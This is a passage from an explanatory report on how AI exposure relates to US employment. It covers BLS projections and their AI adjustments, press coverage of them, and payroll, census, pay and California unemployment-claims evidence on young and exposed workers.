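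The same two forces appear in the projections for broad occupational groups. BLS projects growth of 7.3 percent for computer and mathematical occupations and a decline of 4.0 percent, or 752,100 jobs, for office and administrative support. The projected loss of customer service jobs equals nearly a fifth of that decline. For arts, design and media occupations, BLS writes only that generative AI "may limit demand for some jobs". It expects sales occupations to shrink by 1.4 percent, citing both e-commerce and AI tools.

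### Growth rates, new jobs and openings

Fast-growing occupations can still add few jobs. BLS projects growth of 36.5 percent for solar panel installers and 29.5 percent for wind turbine technicians, but together the two occupations would add fewer than 15,000 jobs. Home health and personal care aides would add 847,300 at half the rate. *Here are the top-growing jobs in the country*, an Axios report on the projections (Peck and Davis, 2026), lists the next largest gains as stockers and order fillers (250,700), fast food counter workers (233,300) and registered nurses (194,700).

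Neither number counts openings, which also arise when workers retire or move to another occupation. These replacement openings usually far outnumber new jobs. For plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters, Nordqvist reports a projected gain of about 34,500 jobs over the decade but an average of 42,000 openings a year. That is 420,000 openings over ten years, about twelve times the number of new jobs. Electricians are projected to gain 75,900 jobs over the decade and have about 72,700 openings a year.

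This matters most for a shrinking occupation. A decline of 5 percent over ten years averages about half a percent a year, and many more customer service representatives than that are likely to leave each year. Employers could therefore cut the occupation to its projected size and still hire steadily throughout the decade.

BLS advises readers to focus on the direction and relative size of a projected change rather than its exact value. Web developers' projected growth of nearly 4 percent should therefore be read as average, since the half-point difference from the economy as a whole is too small to mean much. The gap between data scientists and customer service representatives is large enough to be meaningful.

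### How AI gets into a projection

BLS accounts for AI mostly in the last step of its method, when it divides each industry's workers among occupations.

Suppose an industry employs 1 million people in 2025, and 10 percent of them, or 100,000, are clerks. BLS expects the industry to grow 5 percent by 2035, to 1.05 million. If clerks kept their 10 percent share, there would be 105,000 clerks. But a BLS economist concludes that AI will let fewer clerks do the same work, and lowers their share to 9 percent. That leaves 94,500 clerks, so the published projection is a decline of 5.5 percent.

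If the same industry instead grew 15 percent, to 1.15 million, the same cut in the clerks' share would leave 103,500 clerks, and BLS would project growth of 3.5 percent. In both cases, the allowance for AI is a tenth of the clerks the industry would otherwise have employed, and the industry's own growth determines whether the projection shows growth or decline. Projected growth in an occupation therefore does not show that BLS expects AI to have no effect on it.

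BLS publishes its reasons for changing an occupation's share in a table of factors. The Bureau of Labor Statistics table for the previous projections, covering 2024 to 2034, labels each reason by type. They include changes in demand, in productivity and in outsourcing, the replacement of labor by equipment or software, and the replacement of one occupation by another. Some occupations have several reasons:

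- **Computer programmers** lose share because automation makes them more efficient. In computer systems design firms, they also lose it because other computer occupations do more of the programming.
- **Information security analysts** gain share because of cyberattacks, with a small offset for the efficiency that AI brings to their work.
- **Personal financial advisors** gain share in finance because the population is aging. Robo-advisors, which manage investments automatically, partly offset the gain.
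- **Training and development specialists** gain share because AI and other new technologies create a need for training.
- **Human resources specialists** gain share in several industries because companies contract out this work. AI does not come into the explanation at all.

Financial advisors and human resources specialists both have very high exposure in the new table. The Bureau judged that another factor would outweigh the effect of automation on financial advisors, and it found no effect of AI on human resources specialists large or certain enough to include. The entries give the direction of each change and the reason for it but not its size, so readers cannot work out how much the Bureau adjusted its projections for AI.

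BLS derives the total number of jobs from the projected labor force and assumes full employment, so nearly everybody who wants a job in 2035 has one. If AI raised productivity faster than in the past but equally in every industry, BLS explains, output would be higher but projected total employment would not change. If productivity rose faster in some industries than in others, jobs would move between them.

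The projections could not show AI causing mass unemployment, whatever the Bureau's economists thought about it. When they project fewer clerks, the method in effect moves those workers to other jobs. The 5.9 million jobs that BLS expects the economy to add reflect the size of the future labor force, so they are not evidence that AI will leave total employment intact.

### Choosing which occupations to study

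BLS was already using exposure scores in its projections program before it published any of its own. Program staff first used the scores of Felten and colleagues, and later those of Eloundou and colleagues, to find the occupations that AI was most likely to affect, according to their poster *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*. They then researched those occupations and adjusted some of the projections.

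The economists used the scores to choose which occupations to research, not to set the adjustments. This is sensible, since nobody can study 800 occupations closely every year, but it means that the categories and the projections are not independent. An occupation with a high score was more likely to be studied closely, and so more likely to have its projection adjusted for AI. If high exposure goes with weaker projected growth, part of the reason may be that the economists paid more attention to high-scoring occupations.

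By the latest round, BLS's research went beyond the exposure scores. BLS lists government data, scholarly articles and expert interviews among its sources, and says the research covered image and video generation and agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) as well as LLMs. Most of the changes were in computer, arts and media, business, sales and office occupations, and in the legal services industry. In some occupations, staff adjusted or removed a factor that earlier projections had already included, rather than adding a new one.

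Machovec, Rieley and Rolen describe the approach in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025), with case studies of occupations from the 2023–33 projections. Their article reflects what the Bureau knew about AI in June 2024. The poster covers the next round, 2024–34, and its examples show how an economist reasons from a technology to a projection.

Claims adjusters decide what an insurer should pay for damage. Bureau of Labor Statistics staff note that insurers already photograph sites with drones instead of sending an examiner. The staff expect AI to analyze the photographs and produce a first estimate of the payout. Appraisers of damaged cars can use the same software. For credit analysts, AI can combine many facts about a borrower into an overall judgment, which the staff call the essence of a credit rating.

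The Bureau's staff reason that chatbots sort customers' problems by topic and difficulty, leaving customer service representatives with the harder ones. They add that because each representative gets more done, a company may need fewer of them even as its customers increase. Across office and business occupations, the staff expect AI to moderate or reduce demand for workers but not eliminate it.

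Employment in computer occupations is harder to predict, because AI can both reduce and increase the need for these workers. LLMs write, test and document code, and they allow people in other occupations to do some programming, including some web design. That should reduce the need for web developers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics poster also lists factors that could increase the need for computer workers: demand for AI tools and better computer infrastructure, the possibility that AI-assisted code is less secure and so needs more testing, and the possibility that customers may buy more software if AI makes it cheaper to produce.

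Whether that last effect saves jobs depends on how much more customers buy. Suppose AI lets each developer produce 25 percent more software. If sales rise 40 percent, the industry needs 1.40 ÷ 1.25 = 1.12 times as many developers, a gain of 12 percent. If sales rise only 10 percent, it needs 1.10 ÷ 1.25 = 0.88 times as many, a loss of 12 percent. The developers' exposure score is the same in both cases because it doesn't measure customer demand.

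Bureau staff expect occupations that focus on design and abstract thinking to do better than those that focus on production. That judgment is plausible for the AI of 2024, but it would no longer hold if AI became as good at designing software as at writing it.

### The case for caution and its weak point

The Bureau's first argument for adjusting only on convincing evidence is historical. Its staff write that people have often predicted that a technology would displace workers, but that displacement, when it came, tended to take longer than technologists expected. Many of the affected occupations kept growing. The Bureau cites Michael Handel's 2022 article *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* for this history and concludes that technology changes occupations gradually.

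The second argument is that an occupation combines many tasks, and employers need time to work out where a new tool fits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics poster adds that a new technology is harder to assess than an improvement to an old one, because nobody yet knows how useful it will be, what it will cost, what regulators will allow or where development will stall.

BLS also regards any adjustment for AI's effect on productivity as highly speculative, because it lacks data on how that effect will differ between industries. It prefers a scenario with a known basis, which it revises every year. The next projections, for 2026 to 2036, are due in 2027.

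The historical evidence comes from technologies such as computers and industrial machinery, and Handel's article appeared a few months before ChatGPT. If AI spreads faster than those technologies did, the past is a poor guide, and a method that requires convincing evidence will adjust projections late for the occupations where readers most need them.

The Bureau does not dispute this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics poster states that the methods "are not designed for extremely rapid structural change". That is honest, but it leaves readers to decide whether the change will be rapid, which they hoped the projections would help them judge.

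Yearly revision is a good remedy for a state agency that sets its training budget each year, but it is less help to a student who chooses a four-year degree based on the 2026 figures. By the time several revisions have come out, the student will have finished most of the degree and cannot easily reverse the decision.

Requiring convincing evidence may also lead BLS to include more of AI's job gains than its job losses in the projections, even if it applies the same standard to both. Orders for data centers and electricity are visible now, so the case for more electricians is easy to make, but jobs that companies will not fill in 2032 do not appear in today's data. The size of this bias is hard to judge because BLS does not publish the size of each adjustment. BLS does account for some displacement, since it projects large losses in office work.

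On balance, the Bureau's caution is defensible for a single official projection, which needs a firmer basis than an economist's guess about AI. It would be easier to defend if BLS also published a second scenario with faster productivity growth in the industries that use AI most, with those rates clearly labeled as assumptions. The lack of data is a good reason to keep such rates out of the main projection, but a weaker reason not to show what they would imply.

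### Growth among exposed occupations, by education

Michael Horrigan and Erik Vasilauskas of the W.E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research have compared exposure with projected growth across the whole economy. Horrigan is the institute's president and spent more than 30 years at BLS. The institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research* (2026) summarizes the study, which Horrigan presented to about 260 Bureau staff.

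The study uses its own exposure index, not the Bureau's categories, which came out three weeks after the institute published its summary. Horrigan and Vasilauskas built the index by evaluating 2,087 of O\*NET's detailed work activities. On this index, documentation, data analysis, scheduling and computer work are the most exposed, and physical work, caregiving and in-person contact are the least. The researchers then divided occupations into four exposure groups and looked up the Bureau's projections for 2024 to 2034, which are one round older than the current set.

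Projected employment grew in all four groups. Within the most exposed group, however, it depended heavily on the education that an occupation typically requires:

| Education typically required, most exposed occupations | Projected change, 2024–34 |
|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or higher | +7.2% |
| Some college or an associate's degree | −4.2% |
| High school diploma or less | −3.6% |

The exposed occupations that require a degree account for nearly 40 percent of all projected job growth. Nearly everyone in legal, business and financial occupations is in the most exposed group, as are about three-quarters of people in computer and mathematical occupations. This fits the News International's report that about half of the Bureau's very high category is well paid and growing.

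The Upjohn Institute suggests that AI may complement workers in some knowledge-intensive professions while taking over more routine clerical work. That may be right, but the study cannot test it because its growth figures are the Bureau's projections. Those projections already include BLS economists' judgment that AI will help software developers and reduce the need for clerks, so they are not independent evidence of the pattern. They also reflect other influences on each occupation, such as an aging population's demand for financial advice.

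The study shows that treating exposure as a forecast of decline contradicts the Bureau's projections. Among exposed occupations, education is a better guide than exposure to which ones the Bureau projects will grow and which will shrink.

An earlier version of the work had similar results with a different index. As the Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* describes, the 2025 report adapted a method from the Pew Research Center, scored 16 kinds of task that AI might affect, and used the 2023–33 projections. Those projections showed employment growing for accountants, information security analysts and engineers, and shrinking for data entry workers, payroll clerks and customer service representatives. They were mixed for occupations that require some college or an associate's degree, whereas in the newer study the exposed occupations in that group are projected to decline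 most. This difference does not show that the outlook for those workers got worse, because both the index and the projections changed between the two versions.

### How the press has read the figures

TechInformed got the main point right. It describes the categories as relative, contrasts customer service representatives with web developers, and explains that AI is only one cause of the decline in typing and telephone jobs. Nordqvist is also careful to attribute growth in the skilled trades to expected demand for labor, not protection from AI. Readers may still infer from his article that these jobs are growing because AI cannot do them. The best counterexample is one the article itself gives, food preparation workers, whose jobs are hands-on but projected to decline.

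Peck and Davis do not use the categories. They find "a more nuanced picture" in the projections than talk of an AI job apocalypse would suggest, which fairly describes what BLS published. But they present the entire projected decline of 752,100 office and administrative support jobs under the heading of losses that result from AI and automation. BLS makes the weaker claim that automation tools, including AI, are likely to reduce demand for several occupations in that group. Peck and Davis also name AI as a cause of job losses in manufacturing, where the Bureau mentions only automated machinery and processes in its release.

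The mistakes in The News International are more basic. The article opens by saying that BLS has quantified which jobs AI touches most and whether this is shrinking hiring, but the exposure table gives ranks rather than amounts and contains nothing about hiring. The newspaper also reports 174,700 "job openings" for software developers. This must be the net number of new jobs, because the same sentence says the occupation will grow to nearly 1.9 million. The number of openings over ten years will be several times larger. The article does explain later that very high exposure does not indicate whether a job is at risk.

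The newspaper adds that human resources specialists have very high exposure partly because of résumé screening. This is a reasonable guess, but BLS used the median of ranks for whole occupations, which does not identify the tasks behind an occupation's exposure.

Rankings of places can also confuse readers, because they mix the Bureau's data with other people's judgments of exposure. Local newspapers have reprinted *Where AI could reshape the most jobs* (2026), a study by the personal finance company SmartAsset that ranks states by the share of their workers in highly exposed occupations. The study takes its employment figures from BLS and its list of occupations from a Virginia state agency, which in June 2026 named 26 occupations as being at the highest risk of disruption by AI. Washington State ranks first, with 5.7 percent of its workers in those occupations, and Mississippi ranks last,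 with 1.9 percent.

Those percentages depend on how many occupations are on the list. This list has 26, so even in the top state only about one worker in 18 counts as exposed. A ranking based on the 206 occupations in the Bureau's top category would produce much larger shares and possibly a different order.

CultureMap Dallas' *Texas ranks among top 10 states where AI could disrupt jobs* (2026) uses stronger language than the title of the SmartAsset study it covers. It calls Texas one of the "most at-risk" states for AI job disruption and ranks it ninth, based on 500,000 workers, or 3.55 percent of the state's workforce. SmartAsset's title uses the word "reshape" for AI's effect on jobs, though its text also refers to risk.

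The difference in wording matters because a state can look endangered for having many workers in an occupation that BLS expects to grow. SmartAsset attributes Washington's first place partly to its large number of software developers. BLS projects that the country will have 174,700 more of them by 2035, a growth rate about three times that of employment overall.

Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* warns against this kind of reading. It notes that studies using exposure scores have found positive, negative and neutral effects on employment, partly because they calculate exposure in different ways. A newspaper that uses one score and one list of occupations relies on all the choices made in producing them, and its readers rarely learn what those choices were.

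## Jobs, pay and unemployment claims in exposed occupations

Exposure scores can be checked against employment records since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, without relying on the Bureau's projections. Economists who have used these records find no large fall in total employment in exposed occupations. Several find that young people are getting fewer of those jobs, but they disagree about how much of the decline is due to AI.

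### Why exposure can raise or lower employment

AI reduces the hours of work an employer needs for the same output, but lower prices may increase sales enough to make up for those hours, as with software developers. The extra sales also require more of the tasks that AI cannot do, so demand can rise for people with the skills to do them.

Suppose an accounting firm has 100 clients, each needing 10 hours of bookkeeping from junior staff and 10 hours of advice from senior staff. AI cuts the bookkeeping to 5 hours per client, and the firm lowers its price.

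| | Clients | Junior hours | Senior hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| With AI, no new clients | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| With AI, 30 new clients | 130 | 650 | 1,300 | 1,950 |
| With AI, 60 new clients | 160 | 800 | 1,600 | 2,400 |

Total work falls by 25 percent, falls by 2.5 percent or rises by 20 percent, depending on how many clients the lower price attracts. The exposure of the junior job is the same in all three cases. With 130 clients, total hours hardly change, so a study of the firm's whole workforce would not show the 35 percent fall in junior hours.

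### Young workers in payroll records

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used ADP's records and reported a 16 percent relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. An August 2026 revision put the gap at 19 percent.

For the revision, they followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure, using GPT-4's ratings and the middle version of the Eloundou score, which gives half credit for tasks that need added software. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three.

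For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations at the start, there were 89 at the end. If those occupations had kept pace with less exposed ones, there would have been 110. The 19 percent figure is the gap between 89 and 110. The number of young workers in exposed occupations fell by only 11 percent, and the rest of the gap, about half, comes from growth in less exposed occupations.

The 16 percent estimate adjusts for changes that affected whole firms, while the 19 percent figure is a plain comparison of growth rates. By the plain comparison, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it has widened by four percentage points in about a year.

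Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. Because 22- to 25-year-olds make up less than a tenth of the sample, their losses barely affect the total. Employment in the most exposed group still grew by 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample. Atkinson and Yamco, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, calculate that even if the whole decline among exposed young workers had turned into unemployment, it would have raised the national unemployment rate by only 0.1 percentage point.

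Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer newcomers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, in both exposed and less exposed occupations. The fall in hiring matters more to students than the small effect on national unemployment, because they will be looking for jobs when they leave college.

The researchers also separated automation from augmentation, using Anthropic's classification of Claude conversations. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) of automation. Augmentation had no clear relationship with employment at that age. Among workers aged 41 to 49, growth was about 2.4 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of augmentation.

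If this finding is right, one of the most useful things to know about an exposed occupation is whether people use AI to replace a task or assist with it, but the Bureau's categories do not show this.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can most easily replace codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice and mentoring. Employment grew more slowly for young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge and faster for experienced workers in those that rely on tacit knowledge. But the pattern for young workers is no longer statistically significant once the researchers account for education, so it may be due more to the job market for college graduates than to AI.

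### Other explanations for the gap

Exposed occupations employ more college graduates, pay more and are easier to do from home than other occupations. Any shock to office work since 2022 could therefore look like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive, not causal.

Education is the hardest of these differences to rule out as an explanation. Before any adjustment, the researchers find that employment of young workers grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The gap falls to 9 points when they adjust for the share of workers with a college degree, and to 8 points when they also adjust for interest rates and remote work. After that last adjustment, the gap is no longer statistically significant.

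Which figure is better depends on why young graduates are struggling. If the pandemic damaged their schooling, the adjustment correctly removes a separate cause. But if AI is hurting them by replacing what people learn in college, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The two explanations are hard to separate with this data, because at most 35 percent of workers have degrees in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. Still, the gap also appears among occupations where few workers have degrees, so worse schooling for college graduates cannot explain all of it.

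The pandemic also complicates the timing. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then started to fall well before ChatGPT was released. It has fallen 30 points since that peak. The first 13 points or so had reversed the pandemic gain by late 2022, and the remaining 17 took relative employment below its level in 2018 and 2019. A return to normal after the pandemic would not explain the further 17-point fall, but another cause that began before ChatGPT's release could have continued after it.

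Interest rates are another possible explanation, since the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. In a February 2026 reply to critics, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that higher rates affect employment overall but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed jobs. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves their estimate at 18 points. However, the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how higher rates affected technology and finance companies in 2022. The timing supports their argument better, since the gap kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall.

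Researchers disagree about how much remote work accounts for the link between AI exposure and employment. Lambert and Schindler, whose 2026 paper Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss, found that the link weakens considerably once they account for working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to the ADP data and still found that exposed occupations hired a smaller share of young people. Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and job postings rather than ADP data, and they measure seniority by job title and role rather than by age. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

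The ADP sample may exaggerate the gap. ADP's clients tend to be larger firms, and the sample overrepresents workers in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey of households. From 2022 to 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 13 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth in the ADP data. In the survey it grew only 2 points less, a gap too small to distinguish from zero.

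The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ most in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows employment of young workers growing faster in the most exposed occupations and ADP shows it growing more slowly. Part of the difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its 2024 survey. So far, the evidence for a large gap is strong in white-collar industries but weak for the economy as a whole.

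The estimates that adjust for changes at whole firms also now depend more on how the calculation is set up, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge in their summary of the revision. The 16 percent figure that many news reports repeated came from this method.

Some economists give more weight to the general job market. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the largest share of young workers' difficulties between April 2023 and December 2025 to a general drop in job openings, and a smaller but meaningful share, particularly among new college graduates, to demand for AI-related jobs. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen for young people without degrees, who tend to have less exposed jobs, and concludes that AI is probably not driving the weakness.

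That conclusion goes too far, because a general slowdown could hurt both groups while AI makes things worse for one of them. The institute's evidence is a good reason not to blame AI for the whole rise in youth unemployment, but it does not address the difference between more and less exposed occupations.

### Government records on young workers and graduates

ADP's data are private, so government records are an important check on them. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used Census Bureau data that link workers to their employers. The data do not identify occupations, so Tucker compared combinations of industry and state by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Tucker also estimates that changes in monetary policy may explain up to a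 quarter of the relative decline.

A second Census Bureau paper, *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), follows college graduates. The researchers calculate each major's exposure score from the occupations its graduates entered before LLMs became widespread, so the score does not change if graduates later move into different work. If 60 percent of a major's graduates had entered an occupation with a score of 0.7 and 40 percent had entered one with a score of 0.4, the major would score (0.6 × 0.7) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.58.

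*Graduating into Disruption* linked graduation records to records of employment and pay. Initial employment fell by 5 percentage points for graduates from the most exposed majors, and their earnings fell by 13 percent, according to the Census Bureau's summary of the paper, published on September 9, 2026.

*A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (Hill, 2026) describes a comparison of successive graduating classes, with majors sorted into ten groups by AI exposure and 2022 as the baseline. Graduates count as employed if they had any job in the quarter after graduation. Those from the most exposed majors moved away from the information and professional services sectors and toward retail, restaurants and hotels, which pay less. The differences shrink as graduates gain experience, partly because more of them change jobs, but do not disappear within the period studied.

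Following people wherever they work captures outcomes that counting jobs in an occupation misses. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a coffee shop is not in a count of young programmers, while the graduate data show them as employed but on lower pay.

But the paper also has difficulty separating AI's effect from other causes. Hill notes that earnings in the most exposed group had already weakened before ChatGPT and that technology companies had begun to cut back on hiring. Hill still considers it increasingly likely that AI is making things worse for people starting their careers.

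The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads Are Responding to the Rise of AI* found no sign that young graduates were working in occupations outside their field. This may be compatible with the Census results, because Orr and colleagues observed a shift between sectors, not occupations. A data analyst at a supermarket chain, for example, works in retail but can still be in the field they studied. Some of the shift could be of this kind, which would be less worrying than a move from programming to waiting tables.

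### A longer comparison of men and women

Over a longer period and among workers of all ages, employment has grown faster in more exposed occupations. The Pew Research Center's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026) compares employment in 2017–19 with employment from January 2023 to June 2026. It uses the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate, and Pew's own exposure score, which uses O\*NET data.

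| AI exposure score | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.9% | −0.1% | −2.6% |
| 3.5 | +17.8% | +0.5% | +9.3% |

Men's employment grew much faster in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones, while women's employment growth hardly differed between the two. According to Smith, workers without a bachelor's degree account for most of the gap between the sexes.

Men and women hold different kinds of exposed jobs, which may be part of the reason. In the ADP data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that men in the most exposed occupations are more concentrated than women in technical work such as software development. They also found steeper declines for young women than for young men, because more young women work in the exposed occupations that are shrinking.

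Smith's results do not contradict the payroll findings. The comparison starts in 2017, so it includes several years of growth in office and technical work before most people had heard of LLMs. It also combines all ages, so a decline among the youngest workers could easily disappear in the total. For the same reasons, the comparison is poor evidence that AI has created jobs in exposed occupations.

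### What has happened to pay

Pay in AI-exposed sectors looks stronger than hiring. Since fall 2022, average weekly pay has risen 7.5 percent nationwide, 8.5 percent in the most exposed industries and 16.7 percent in computer systems design, according to a Dallas Fed analysis reported in the Dallas Express. Davis, who wrote the analysis, argues that pay and employment should both fall if AI were simply automating jobs. Davis's explanation is that experience has become more valuable in exposed occupations.

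But average pay can rise even if nobody gets a raise. Suppose a team has five experienced workers earning $2,000 a week and five newcomers earning $1,000, for an average of $1,500. If two newcomers leave and the company does not replace them, the average rises 8 percent, to $1,625. A drop in entry-level hiring could therefore produce some of the pay growth that Davis attributes to the value of experience.

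Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by looking separately at people who stayed with the same firm and at new hires. Inflation-adjusted base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed occupations for those who stayed. Starting pay for young new hires had no obvious relationship with exposure. Both differences were small compared with the gap in employment. ADP's base pay figures leave out bonuses, commissions and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

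Economic theory does not clearly predict the effect on pay either. David Autor and Neil Thompson, whose work Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, argue that the effect depends on which tasks technology takes over. If it takes over simple tasks, the occupation may have fewer workers, but they may earn more for their expertise. If it takes over expert tasks, pay may fall. The two effects could be canceling each other out, or employers may be slow to change salaries.

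The 13 percent fall in graduates' earnings is compatible with stable salaries in exposed occupations, because salary figures for an occupation include only the people who work in it. A new programmer can start on the usual salary while a classmate who could not find a programming job earns much less elsewhere.

### The 18 occupations that the Bureau flagged earlier

In a November 2024 article, published before the exposure categories, the Bureau named 18 occupations that AI was likely to affect. The Bureau released new employment figures on May 15, 2026, and the headline of Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) linked job losses in these occupations to AI.

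Employment in the 18 occupations, which have about 10 million jobs, fell by 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8 percent. The Daily Herald version adds that excluding medical secretaries and assistants, whose numbers are growing with health care, employment fell by 1.6 percent for the second year in a row.

Customer service representatives lost the most jobs, 130,180, or 4.8 percent. Secretaries other than medical, legal and executive secretaries lost 31,030 jobs, and sales representatives for nontechnical wholesale and manufactured products lost 28,670. Since May 2022, the steepest declines have been among credit authorizers, checkers and clerks (26.2 percent), broadcast announcers and radio disc jockeys (20.8 percent), and sales engineers (13.2 percent).

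The result for the group depends heavily on which occupations it includes. There is a reasonable case for leaving out medical secretaries, because an aging population needs more health care regardless of AI. But leaving out customer service representatives instead gives the opposite result. They had about 2.7 million jobs in 2024 and lost many more than the group's net loss of about 20,000, so employment in the other 17 occupations grew by roughly 1.5 percent, faster than employment overall. The figures are better evidence of a decline in customer service than of one across AI-exposed work.

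The choice of occupations also limits what the comparison can show. The Bureau wrote that the list "should not be considered exhaustive or definitive" and described its entries as examples where it was reasonable to expect AI to have an effect. The new table covers every occupation, whether or not anyone expects its employment to change, so an analysis of the 18 occupations does not test the new categories.

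The data come from the Bureau's Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey, which the Bureau cautions against using as a time series. The survey is designed to describe occupations at one point in time, and each year's estimates combine responses that employers gave over three years. Estimates for consecutive years therefore share many responses, so a sudden change can take several years to show up fully. Changes in methods or in how employers classify their staff can also look like changes in employment. A large decline over several years is more believable than a one-percentage-point difference in a single year.

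### California's tracker of unemployment claims

To look for AI's effects on layoffs, California's Employment Development Department and the California Policy Lab, a research center at the University of California, built a tracker that counts new unemployment insurance claims by the AI exposure of the claimant's last occupation. The lab announced it on June 25, 2026, in *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends*.

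*Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracker that uses the last occupation people choose from a menu when they file a claim. The tracker gives each occupation two scores: the middle version of the Eloundou score, for potential exposure, and an early Anthropic score based on Claude usage, for observed exposure. The top quarter of scores counts as high exposure, the bottom quarter as low and the rest as moderate. Customer service representatives and software developers are in the high group, and heavy truck drivers and nursing assistants are in the low group.

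Hyman and colleagues found no statewide surge in unemployment claims from exposed occupations through May 2026. Highly exposed occupations accounted for 30.3 percent of claims in 2023–25, up from 27.8 percent in 2017–19, but the researchers found no statistically significant increase from the pre-pandemic period.

They did find increases in some groups. Among people with bachelor's degrees, monthly claims from highly exposed occupations rose from roughly 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from highly exposed occupations also rose by more than 50 percent in the San Francisco Bay Area, and increased statewide in the information and professional services industries.

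The early part of this rise probably has little to do with AI. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and began laying people off as the boom ended. The average exposure of Bay Area claims started to rise several months before ChatGPT was released. Hyman and colleagues find it harder to explain why claims have stayed high into 2026. They think AI may be part of the reason, but they cannot tell from claims which employers had adopted it.

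To test the tracker, the researchers looked at six large employers that had publicly linked mass layoffs to AI. New unemployment claims from their former staff were at about 100 a week before jumping in the week of the layoffs. Most of the increase came from highly exposed occupations, and the researchers estimate that 58 percent of the affected workers filed within ten weeks.

The test shows that the tracker can quickly detect large layoffs of exposed workers, but not that it can identify whether AI caused them. A software company that lost its biggest customer would also lay off many exposed workers, and their claims would look the same.

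The tracker also does not count the number of people employed in each group, so a growing occupation will tend to produce more claims even if a worker's chance of losing a job stays the same. It misses people who are self-employed, quickly find other work or do not qualify for benefits. Young people often have not worked long enough to qualify. They also cannot file a claim for a job they never got, so the tracker would probably miss most of the hiring decline in the ADP data.

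Results since the June report have been uneventful. In the latest update to the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), the three-month average of claims from occupations with high potential exposure fell from about 50,500 in September to 49,800 in October. The average for occupations with high observed exposure fell from about 65,800 to 64,500. Both changes are within the usual range. Monthly figures need care because seasonal adjustment can change their direction. In the September update, the lab reported a modest increase after adjusting for the time of year, but the unadjusted average for potential exposure had fallen by 4.4 percent.

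California officials want to use the tracker as an early warning. According to the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Introducing The Nation's First AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026), it should help the state decide where people may need job-search help, retraining or guidance on health coverage. EDD also plans to monitor the labor market with exposure measures like the Bureau's, and to keep following the Bureau's projections for signs of how employment might change. The state has separately put nearly $750,000 into an AI strategy for its 45 local workforce boards, which provide job training and employment services.

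EDD does not say that the Bureau's categories will replace the tracker's own groups, and the October figures still use the Eloundou and Anthropic scores. Adding the categories as a third option would be better than replacing the groups, because the tracker now reports potential and observed exposure separately, while the Bureau combines them in one label. Replacing the groups would also prevent comparison with earlier claims unless the state reclassified all of those claims.

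### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from what each source counts.

| Source | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Full-time jobs at a fixed set of firms | Jobs at new firms and many small ones |
| Tucker | Jobs and hires by industry and state | Differences between occupations within an industry |
| Orr and colleagues | Graduates' employment and earnings in any sector | Young people without a bachelor's degree |
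| Smith | Men's and women's employment, by exposure | Whether a change came before or after ChatGPT |
| Hyman and colleagues | New unemployment claims | People whom employers never hired |

The accounting firm with 130 clients could produce nearly all of these results at once. If it didn't replace junior staff who left, payroll records would show fewer young workers, but the state would receive no unemployment claims. The firm's total employment would barely change, and its average pay would rise because a larger share of its staff would be senior. A graduate the firm would once have hired might take a lower-paid job in a shop.

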